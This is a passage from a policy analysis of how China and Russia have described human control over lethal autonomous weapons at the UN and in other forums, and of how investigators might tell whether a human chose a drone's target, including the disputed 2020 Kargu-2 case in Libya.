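The same drone also does not meet China's definition of an acceptable weapon. An acceptable weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy", but it must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it "at any time", and it must comply with the laws of war, including the rule that attackers distinguish civilians from soldiers. Nobody can suspend a drone whose radio is off, so it does not qualify even if it hits only military trucks.

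So the drone belongs to neither category, and the paper has no rule for it. Permitting every weapon that lacks at least one of the five traits would fill the gap, but it would allow nearly all the autonomous weapons that armies might want. Forbidding every weapon that people can't suspend would also fill it, but would rule out many of those weapons. The wording doesn't settle the matter. China introduced the traits with "include but not limited to", which might mean the list could grow, but it suggested a legal instrument only for weapons with all five.

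If the crew keeps the radio on and can order the drone to stop, the drone becomes acceptable, at least until somebody jams the link. If people must be able to suspend it "at any time", it would have to break off its attack whenever it lost contact, yet armies want autonomy mainly so that weapons can keep working without contact. Taken literally, China's standard for an acceptable weapon is stricter on this point than the Pentagon's directive.

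China's proposed ban, by contrast, covers much less than the draft description by the GGE on LAWS. Our drone fits that description and the PLA dictionary's definition of an "AI weapon", but the ban would not cover it.

### A narrow ban or a promise to supervise

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, reads China's position more suspiciously in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that because China would prohibit only weapons with all five traits, it has drawn "a remarkably narrow line" that allows many of the capabilities it is developing. He thinks the position fits human supervision of weapons better than human approval of each strike, and that it requires China to give up very little.

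A state gives up almost nothing by renouncing a weapon that kills regardless of the target, learns unpredictably and can't be stopped. Few generals would want one, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Kania wrote in 2018 that a ban of this kind could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise everything outside it. She noted that even limited human involvement, or a failsafe for shutting the weapon down, would take it out of China's definition. She also suggested that China's motive might be to put pressure on its opponents, which is how PLA doctrine uses international law. A popular call for a ban, she argued, might constrain democracies more than China.

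The evidence that China intended a loophole is weaker than the evidence that one exists. Mako infers China's purpose from the effect of its wording, and he doesn't name a Chinese weapon that the wording protects. He also says that Chinese diplomats hold to "meaningful human control", but the 2022 paper uses only "human control", which it does not define.

Chinese delegates have given another explanation. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes researchers who interviewed some of them. The researchers thought that China's definition set "an extremely high threshold", but the delegates did not consider it narrow. They expected that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they were sincere, they were drafting a ban on something they feared an opponent would build.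 Americans have the same worry about China, and the Chinese fear could just as easily rest on worst-case planning or mirror imaging.

On the more trusting reading, the definition of an acceptable weapon matters most in the 2022 paper, and the five traits only mark the extreme. A government that wanted only freedom for its engineers had no need to write that people must be able to suspend every acceptable weapon at any time, or to ask for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life and training for the people who develop and use it. The promise has also been fairly steady. The 2025 white paper says that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control, and Meng said in 2026 that the final decision over weapon systems must remain in human hands.

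Anyone who accepts that reading has to explain why China left enforcement to each country. According to the 2022 paper, countries "should decide on their own specific measures" in light of their national situation. Because each army would interpret the standard for itself, a country could endorse a demanding standard whether or not it intended to follow it.

The white paper also says weapons should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This reason is narrower than it first appears, because a drone that attacks a truck where headquarters told it to search has done nothing unauthorised, even if nobody chose that truck. The reason reflects the Party's interest in obedience, covered in the discussion of PLA writing, and it protects the chain of command better than it protects the people in the search area.

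The two readings are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. The proposed ban is narrow whatever the motive behind it. China's promise of supervision is broad, but China itself judges whether it has kept that promise. A Chinese proposal to make suspension "at any time" a requirement in a binding text would be better evidence of a real commitment, because other states could then reject it or hold China to it.

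### Waiting until conditions are mature

China says it supports a treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", as a Chinese statement put it in 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used similar wording in October 2025, "when the conditions are mature", and Meng repeated the condition in 2026. According to the October statement, countries should first agree on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of the regulation.

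This order makes some sense, since diplomats can't write a useful ban without agreeing on what it bans. The condition must concern agreement among governments rather than mature technology, because countries adopted the blinding-laser protocol, China's own model, before any army had used such lasers widely. But in a body that works by consensus, any government can keep the condition unmet by disagreeing about the definition. Mako argues that China's five traits help to do this, because they are far from what most other countries want to prohibit. If so, China's position is delaying the agreement that China is waiting for.

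The condition also has no date and no test, so China can invoke it indefinitely. It left China room to abstain when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in November 2025, while the United States and Russia voted against. China commits to even less in other documents from that month. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW supports further discussion and progress "as soon as possible", but does not include the five traits or a new definition. The white paper calls a binding treaty "the fundamental solution" to an arms race in space. For military AI, it calls only for an "international mechanism" and a "governance framework", and does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons.

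The white paper and the working paper are both dated 27 November 2025. The white paper restates the principle that weapons should be under human control, while the working paper does not use the phrase "human control". China could change its emphasis between documents without changing its policy, so reading the working paper alone could wrongly suggest that China had dropped the principle.

In September 2026 China joined the consensus on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which gave it half of what it had asked for, but the scope of the rules remained unsettled. If China still says that conditions are immature, it will have to rely on the disagreement about scope. Its response to a proposal to ban weapons that nobody can stop would be more informative than another endorsement of human control.

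### Nuclear weapons

China made its clearest commitment on human control, which concerns nuclear weapons, outside the Geneva talks. According to the White House's account, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had urged China and Russia to do the same.

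The three Western powers had promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. Xi could still formally make that decision while software that interprets radar warnings or recommends a response shapes what he believes. The sentence also does not cover conventional weapons, and neither government included a way to check compliance.

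The promise is still quite believable, because it fits what China's leaders have reason to want. According to the 2025 white paper, China's nuclear command is highly centralised, and units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission. A leader who has built such a system gives up nothing by promising that no machine will take the decision away from him.

China restated a more general promise in November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. The three leaders affirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

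### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of conferences, known as REAIM, on the responsible use of AI in the military. At the first, in The Hague that February, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not.

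None of these texts was binding, so endorsing them would not have placed China under any legal duty. China may have refused because it objected to the forum. In the 2025 white paper, the government says that rules and codes of conduct made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms, and it wants the UN to have the main role. That objection would explain why China refused to endorse the Seoul and A Coruña texts, but not why it endorsed the one from The Hague, which belongs to the same series. Alternatively, China may have been comfortable with a general text but not with a detailed one.

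We can't tell from the refusals which explanation is right, and neither implies that China wants to remove people from decisions. Two months after Seoul, Xi accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons. The American refusal in 2026 is another reason for caution, because few people who read China's absence as a sign of its plans would read Washington's the same way.

### The dialogue with Washington

China and the United States have also begun to talk directly. Their teams held consultations on AI shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, using Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries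 also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents that involve AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

The new US-China AI dialogue is mainly a forum for the risks of advanced AI in general. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides warn each other of serious incidents and exchange methods for testing new models. They would also compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* names Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, neither of whom runs a military, as the officials who met to create the dialogue.

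Weapons came up at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He also said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' long report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

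These are different promises. If a person must take part in every military decision, software can't choose to attack a truck by itself, but if a person must only launch each major operation, a general could order an offensive in the morning and leave ten thousand drones to find their own targets until dark. Bessent may have been speaking loosely. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the agreement, so we have no agreed wording to settle which promise was meant.

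Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He supported the understanding because, without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Bessent's account does not list those decisions. Seven months earlier, the US government's own targeting manual had raised the possibility of completely autonomous systems. If that passage does not change, Washington is taking the promise in its looser sense, and Beijing is free to do the same.

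### Declarations that outsiders cannot check

China is a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so it must review whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. Mako notes that China discloses very little about these reviews, and that other major powers share little about theirs. Foreign inspectors would learn much less from examining a drone than from counting missile launchers, because the drone's owner could change its settings after they left.

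A promise that nobody can check is equally easy to make whether or not a government intends to keep it, so such a promise from China should change our estimate of Chinese practice only slightly. The same applies to American and Russian promises. Silence is also weak evidence, because a government that says little in Geneva may still keep its operators under tight control for its own military reasons.

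China's declarations are better evidence of the rules it would accept. It has repeatedly endorsed human control, and in these papers it never defends a right to let machines choose their targets freely. But it has offered to prohibit only an extreme weapon, kept the details of supervision for itself to decide, and postponed the treaty. Of the possible meanings of "abandoning human control", this comes closest to refusing to be bound. The refusal is partial, since China accepts the idea of a treaty, which Washington and Moscow have resisted.

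Specific declarations are also useful because others can compare them with specific weapons. China's rule that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time is precise enough for this, while "human control" is too vague. If a Chinese manufacturer advertised a loitering munition that its crew could not recall, a foreign diplomat could cite the advertisement and ask which of China's two categories the weapon belonged to.

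## What Russia has told the United Nations, and how the 2026 talks ended

Russia has not offered to ban any autonomous weapons, whereas China has offered to ban an extreme kind. Russia's position has barely changed in five years. Its diplomats argue that existing law covers these weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that each government should choose how its own forces keep control. In 2021 Russia told the Geneva experts that it was committed to human control over autonomous weapons, however advanced they might become. In September 2026 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that Russia's position on regulating the weapons "remains unchanged", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

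Russia gave the experts a working paper on its approach in March 2024, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Gerald Mako draws on the paper in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). His summary closely matches Russia's submission to the UN Secretary-General for the General Assembly's 2024 session, which sets out its full position point by point.

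### Existing law and the officer who gives the order

In that submission, Russia says it sees no convincing reason for immediate restrictions on autonomous weapons and calls it premature even to negotiate "rules of behaviour". The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, and the First Additional Protocol already obliges its parties to review new weapons. Russia opposes a common procedure for these reviews and notes that no state has to publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a Russian review has ever rejected an autonomous weapon.

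Russia also opposes new limits on weapons that do not involve AI. In a paper for the convention's annual meeting, Russia (2024) called proposals to revise the rules on incendiary weapons counterproductive, defended mines other than anti-personnel mines as a legitimate means of defence, and argued that existing law already regulates explosive weapons in populated areas well enough. Because Russia resists nearly every new limit on arms, its opposition to limits on AI weapons is weak evidence of what it plans to do with them.

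Russia is more definite about responsibility, which it places on the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use. That official should understand how the weapon works, decide whether using it is advisable, and plan how to use it. Developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their decisions. Under these principles, people can't escape responsibility by blaming the machine, but the official doesn't have to know which vehicle it will hit.

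In a 2025 submission on military AI, Russia also cited a "Concept", adopted in 2022, on how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. Mako describes it as internal guidelines for human accountability, which would make it the nearest Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But Russia's submission gives little more than the title, and neither Russia nor Mako quotes a passage about who must approve an attack. The Concept is therefore much better evidence that the Russian military has a policy than of how much freedom that policy lets a commander give a weapon.

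Russian diplomats also argue that autonomous weapons can do better than human operators and make fewer mistakes. Among the sources of human error, they list the operator's mental and physical state and his "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". This argument could be humane, since soldiers who hate the enemy commit crimes that a machine would not, or sinister, since conscience is one reason soldiers refuse unlawful orders. It is the closest these papers come to arguing for taking people out of an attack, but Russia uses it to argue against restrictions and still keeps the official who orders the mission.

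### Control by "means other than direct control"

Russia calls human control an important constraint on autonomous weapons. It adds that states should decide on the specific forms and methods, and that "means other than direct control" can be enough. Its 2024 submission lists eight such means, and the 2025 submission repeats them:

1. making the weapon more reliable and tolerant of faults;
2. limiting the types of target;
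3. limiting how long, where and on what scale it operates;
4. intervening in time and deactivating it;
5. testing it in a real operating environment;
6. letting only trained people manage it;
7. controlling the production of its parts and of the finished weapon;
8. controlling how people sort and dispose of its parts.

Limits on targets, area and time affect what the weapon does in a particular attack, as does the power to deactivate it. The other means are mostly quality control and training, which an army would also want for artillery shells.

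A commander can meet this standard without approving a single strike. For example, an officer might use the imaginary loitering munition from the opening section to destroy supply trucks in a valley. He restricts it to military trucks in that valley for the next two hours. The model has passed its field tests, and the crew has trained on it and can call it off by radio. The officer orders the launch and turns to other work, and the software finds and destroys a truck that nobody chose or approved. He can still point to five of Russia's eight means of control, and he is the official responsible. In Mako's account of the Russian argument, commanders likewise keep oversight by planning the mission and retaining the authority to abort it. American policy would allow most of this too, but China's definition of an acceptable weapon is stricter about recalling it.

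It is less clear whether a drone meets Russia's standard if the crew switches the radio off. Russia says that the control system should let "a human operator or the upper-level control system" step in to change how the weapon operates or to deactivate it, but it doesn't define the upper-level system. If that means a headquarters with people in it, a drone that nobody can reach doesn't meet the standard. If it can mean other software, a drone might meet the standard with no person able to stop it. In the same submission, Russia suggests a much stronger safeguard, continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission in an emergency, which would put a human on the loop. But it offers this only as one of several measures that "could be effective" in reducing risk.

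Russia rejects the terms that other governments use for a common standard. In 2024 it objected to "meaningful human control", and in 2025 it also objected to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to a demand for "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". It says these concepts have no relation to law and politicise the discussion. The treaties in force don't define them, but reliability comes first on Russia's own list of means of control, so Russia can't be objecting to reliability itself. It seems mainly to object to letting other states set the standard.

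### Status, or weapons that Russia wants

One explanation for this position is that Russia is claiming great-power status, meaning that nobody may write the rules without its consent. Many of its statements fit this explanation. In 2025 it objected to discussions that leave out major developers of AI-enabled weapons, "including the Russian Federation", and called the Western-led summits on responsible military AI divisive. It also warns against sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the preferences of a particular group of states. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explains Russia's vote against that year's General Assembly resolution, complains mainly that the sponsors wanted a parallel track in New York. Russia can veto any decision in Geneva, but in the General Assembly it has one vote among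 more than 190.

The other explanation is that Russia is protecting weapons it has or wants to have. The concern with status doesn't explain why the same statement opposes "artificial prohibitions" on developing and using autonomous weapons, or why Russia insists that nobody put existing "highly automated" systems in a special category for early restriction. The Kremlin plans to make wide use of AI in its armaments programme for 2027–2036, with air defence among the priorities, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*. That programme gives Russia an obvious reason to avoid a ban.

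Russia could have both motives, and its behaviour in 2026 doesn't show which mattered more, because it got a say in the text and gave up no weapon. Wanting the weapons is more relevant to human control, but it doesn't settle whether Russia is giving that control up. A country may want automated air defences, keep people supervising them, and still refuse to let foreigners write the rules for that supervision.

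### What the experts agreed on 4 September

The Geneva experts began the last session of their mandate on 31 August 2026. On the morning of 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised report. The next day he stopped the clock so that delegations could continue past the deadline. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) records that they finished that night, with the consent of all 128 parties.

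The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that the laws of war apply to it, and requires control and human judgment to ensure that its use is lawful. It also contains measures to reduce risk and hold people accountable. It isn't a treaty, and the chair's mandate was to find elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". Türkiye stated for the record that it read "must" as restating duties that states already had.

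Russia accepted a broader description of autonomous weapons than its earlier papers would suggest. It had wanted a definition that did not rest on functions alone, and had proposed one covering only a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance", used "without any involvement of the operator". A loitering munition, which flies around before it strikes, is arguably ordnance, so Russia's definition could have left out the weapon that worries people most. The agreed description depends on what a system is capable of doing and has no exception for ordnance. The concession commits Russia to little, though, because the same paragraph leaves states free to reach a different understanding later.

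The wording on human control also changed. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September, delegates referred to "control and human judgment", which drops "context-appropriate", a qualifier Russia had specifically rejected, and no longer attaches "human" directly to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the delegations to apply "human" to both nouns. A phrase that doesn't specify whose control it means is easier to reconcile with Russia's "upper-level control system".

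Delegates interpreted the result differently. France's representative said the report reaffirmed that people exercise control over autonomous weapons. Italy's described control as exercised "directly or indirectly", which leaves ample room for Russia's means other than direct control. Both remarks come from an automatic transcript of the following week, and the exact wording of the report matters more.

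Delegates' comments, set beside the December draft, also show what the text lost on the way:

- **Making and keeping weapons.** The draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair deleted this on 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. This was the draft's plainest limit on anything a state does before it uses a weapon.
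- **Changes to the mission.** The draft said that a weapon must not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the operation. A provision on this was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, when Türkiye's delegate explained how she read it. A week later France listed limits on such changes among the elements that were missing, so the delegations seem to have cut the provision, or most of it, in the last hours. It would have stopped a drone sent to hunt trucks in one valley from moving on to the next.
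- **Review of modified weapons.** The draft asked states to review an existing weapon again after any change with a significant effect on how it finds and attacks targets. France and the United States both named this as a point on which the group had not agreed.
- **Kinds of target.** The draft restricted the weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. This limit went before the final week. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, complained in August that the July version no longer confined the weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's worry was a bus that soldiers borrow in the morning and civilians are riding in again by the time the weapon strikes.

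Austria's delegate said that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The accusation is plausible, since both governments had argued that existing law was enough, but it comes from an organisation that opposes them and covers a group of countries, without showing which government asked for which cut. The final text suited Russia better than the December draft, but we can't say that Russia wrote the changes.

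Some governments also saw a gap in the definition because it leaves out weapons that people send against a specific group of targets they have identified. Ireland argued at the start of the session, according to another United Nations transcript, that the operator's knowledge of such a group becomes more outdated the longer the weapon flies and the farther it travels. Bangladesh wanted people to determine the individual targets, and said that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets". Russia's list of means allows what Bangladesh objected to, because it counts a limit on target types as control.

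### Russia's objection in November

The parties to the convention met again on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which was to decide what to do with the report. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Since the parties decide by consensus, this blocked the agenda, and the conference stopped before noon on its first day. Six hours later its president was still trying to resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

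Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to escape criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's remarks in August lend this some support. At the opening of the experts' session, according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted the participation of non-governmental organisations only if they did not politicise the work or, "even worse", make accusations against states. But Russia also had good reason to fear accusations unrelated to autonomy. Mako points out that Russian crews have deliberately attacked civilians with drones that the crews controlled throughout. The block is therefore evidence that Russia dislikes public criticism, but it is almost no evidence of who chooses Russia's targets.

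The parties eventually agreed, early on 21 November, to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, which takes the work to 2028. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the experts will also recommend what legal status it should have, and a binding protocol remains possible. The procedural dispute kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of all parties, but decisions there require consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations at once. The proposal failed, and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, attributes the weaker outcome to opposition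 from arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

Russia had said in September that the group should remain "a forum for discussions". The new mandate goes a little further, since the experts are now supposed to produce an instrument. Russia could have vetoed it but did not. A likely reason is that the failure of the Geneva talks would have strengthened the case for moving them to New York, the outcome Russia has fought hardest. The mandate also commits Russia to very little, because it can still refuse the result in 2028.

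### What a vote against a treaty shows

The General Assembly has voted on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does. The Foreign Ministry's 2024 statement gives only Russia's votes for 2023 and 2024, so the table leaves the four cells for American and Chinese votes in those years empty.

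| Year | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Against | | |
| 2024 | Against | | |
| 2025 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 2026 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The October 2026 resolution called for negotiations and passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

Russia's votes alone don't show that it has dropped human control or means to, though people sometimes read them that way. The same reasoning would apply to the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, which voted with Russia. Yet in September the US delegate praised the report's paragraphs on control and human judgment as "critical advances". Israel has used both the Harpy and Lavender, which give people very different roles, and its vote doesn't show which is typical. North Korea boasted of a torpedo with AI in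 the week before the conference, but that claim leaves open who decides to fire it. Belarus may simply have voted with its ally.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on these issues, counts India among the main opponents of negotiations, but India was not one of the five. China abstained, so judging Russia by its vote would mean judging China less guilty than the United States, a result that few of those who make the claim about rivals would accept.

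The table also shows differences between China and Russia, which the claim usually groups together. After talks in Beijing in February 2024, Russia announced that the two countries' approaches to military AI were close and that they should coordinate in the expert group, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024). Both countries prefer Geneva to other forums, want a shared definition and leave the details of human control to each state, but only China accepts the idea of a treaty.

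The votes do show that Russia refuses to be bound, and refuses more completely than China. This is the second of the five things that "abandoning human control" could mean. Russia has accepted no outside rule that would stop a commander from launching a weapon and leaving the choice of target to software. Other evidence therefore matters more, because the votes can't show whether any Russian commander has done this.

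## How an outsider could tell that no human chose the target

Suppose a loitering munition hits a supply truck, and investigators arrive the next morning. They can measure the crater, photograph the burnt truck and collect pieces of the drone. But they can't tell from the truck whether a soldier picked it out or only told the software to look for trucks, because that depends on the setting the crew used at launch and on what the operator did afterwards.

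Nuclear weapons are easier to investigate than autonomous ones. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that a country needs rows of centrifuges to enrich uranium, whereas autonomy is mostly software and may be "just a setting" on a drone that people otherwise fly by hand. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) had already written in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that where software finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for a person's "go", removing the person could be as simple as throwing a switch in the program.

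### What each trace can establish

The processor is one of the first things to look for in wreckage. Kallenborn considers the absence of a chip designed for AI strong evidence that a drone couldn't act autonomously. Finding one proves little, since the same chip can guide a drone in its final approach to a target that a person picked. Not every autonomous weapon relies on AI, however, as A News notes. A drone without such a chip is unlikely to have hunted trucks by camera, but it might still have hunted radars, as the Harpy does.

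Investigators can learn more from recovered code. If it includes a mode that attacks a class of target without waiting for confirmation, that would prove the drone was capable of such an attack. To learn whether the crew used that mode, investigators would need a log or mission file from that flight. A file that held a search area and the category "truck", with no record of a selected target, would come close to proving that no human chose the target. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that even a weapon's insides won't always reveal what it can do. The sample is also skewed, because a drone that works destroys its own computer along with the target, so investigators mostly examine drones that crashed,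 were shot down or failed to explode.

A drone with no means of receiving commands is a better clue, and Kallenborn calls it strong evidence of autonomous operation. Nobody could redirect such a drone or call it off after launch, but software didn't necessarily choose the target. A drone sent to the coordinates of a bridge that a person chose needs no receiver either. Investigators also have to rule out a control cable, since some drones receive commands through optical fibre. If the drone does have a receiver, the crew may have switched it off, and recordings of radio traffic would help establish this. A video signal that reaches the crew until impact suggests that somebody could watch the attack, but not that they decided anything.

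A strike that continues under jamming rules out human control only from the moment the link fails. If the crew had already selected a truck by then, the drone was using terminal guidance. To show that software chose the truck, an investigator would have to establish that the link failed before the truck came into the camera's view, perhaps because the truck entered the area after the jamming began. People at the point of impact rarely know when either happened, or whether the jammer was working on the right frequency.

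Video from the drone's own camera may show a truck coming into view, a frame appearing around it and the dive. The frame can look the same whether a person or the software put it there. Timing is more useful. Kallenborn and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, both suggest that reactions too fast for a human could reveal that a machine was in control. That would identify a drone that dives a tenth of a second after the truck appears, but not one whose software waits five seconds.

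The ratio of operators to drones is also hard to interpret. Altmann would be suspicious if a swarm split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could direct. Kallenborn says the same of attacks by hundreds of drones, but adds that drones following preset GPS routes would look similar. He thinks drones that change their behaviour in response to events would be stronger evidence. Even then, one officer may have assigned every drone a target before launch. The ratio is most informative when the targets are vehicles that appeared only after launch, because nobody could have listed them in advance.

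People and documents can provide evidence that a weapon's hardware can't. A captured operator can say whether he picked the target, but he may blame the software to escape punishment or tell his captors what they want to hear. A manual shows which modes a crew can use, and perhaps which ones its superiors permit, but not which mode the crew used in a given strike. An intercepted order to launch in automatic mode against any vehicle in a sector, matched to a strike in that sector, would be about the best evidence an outsider could get. But intelligence services collect most such intercepts, and the public sees only what a government releases.

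### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack concerns Libya, not China or Russia. In spring 2020 the forces of the UN-recognised, Turkish-armed Government of National Accord drove the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It attributed the attacks to "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the latter. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish company STM that explodes close to its target. The Panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

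The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks, since the first group consists of larger drones that crews fly remotely. A drone that can attack without a connection to its operator may still have one. The passage includes no date or place for an attack by a Kargu-2, and no claim that one killed anybody. Elsewhere the Panel listed the Kargu-2 simply as a "loitering munition" and illustrated it with a single infographic.

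It is also unclear where the claim came from. Aviation Week's *UN* traced it to a single confidential source, based on a footnote. But the footnote follows the next sentence, which is about the jamming of Haftar's drones, so it may not cover the Kargu-2. The Panel was thorough in showing that the cargo ship Bana had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli, using testimony from three crew members, photographs taken on board and a fuel receipt. It had much less reason to investigate a drone's software, because supplying a Kargu-2 broke the embargo whatever mode it was set to.

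The press took up the story about three months later, after Kallenborn wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) noted that the Panel had not determined whether the drone killed anyone, and KPBS (2021) noted that people can also fly it manually. Other outlets were less careful. The headline of Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* continued "with no human input". Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French commentary, opened by summarising the UN finding as a killing on 27 March 2020, which in the Panel's account is the day the Tripoli government announced its offensive. Later, the trade site Army Recognition's *STM showcases rotary wing kamikaze drone Kargu at ADEX* said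 the Kargu had attacked "without command", in what it said was considered the first attack by drones "on their own initiative".

James Vincent of The Verge checked the story in June 2021. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints his article for law students. Kallenborn told Vincent that the Panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the drone could be used that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Vincent wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drone attacks, but the casualties in the Panel's sentence are air-defence systems.

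STM's chief executive denied the story. According to EurAsian Times (2021), which cites Nikkei Asia, he said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the drone strikes. He said the software only navigates and tells people, animals and vehicles apart. Yet STM's website described an autonomous mode in which algorithms identify the target. Both accounts could be true if the software finds targets and a person approves them. UNIDIR gives little weight to such statements, since arms makers exaggerate their AI when selling and governments deny misusing it. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency also denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but, by Kallenborn's account, acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. STM (2025) has since released footage of six Kargus attacking "designated targets" together, a phrase that does not specify who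 designated them.

The people who knew how the drones had been set belonged to the side that the Panel accused of breaking the embargo. The UN declined to comment, according to a newspaper report archived in the AI Incident Database. The Panel's passage contains no flight log, order or interview with a crew. UNIDIR concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether the attack had crossed the threshold to autonomous war, and that more technical detail would not necessarily have helped, because people disagree about where the threshold is. Hitoshi Nasu, an international lawyer, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that this was the wrong question. In his view, a commander who confines such drones to an area without civilians can meet their legal duties even if nobody supervises the strike.

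### Checking after the attack

Gubrud and Altmann wrote their 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want to limit such weapons. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option. Armies would refuse to show their code, and even if they agreed, they could load a different version once the inspectors had left. The two therefore proposed to check human control after each attack, in a scheme that Altmann updated in 2024:

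1. During an attack, the army records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and the commander.
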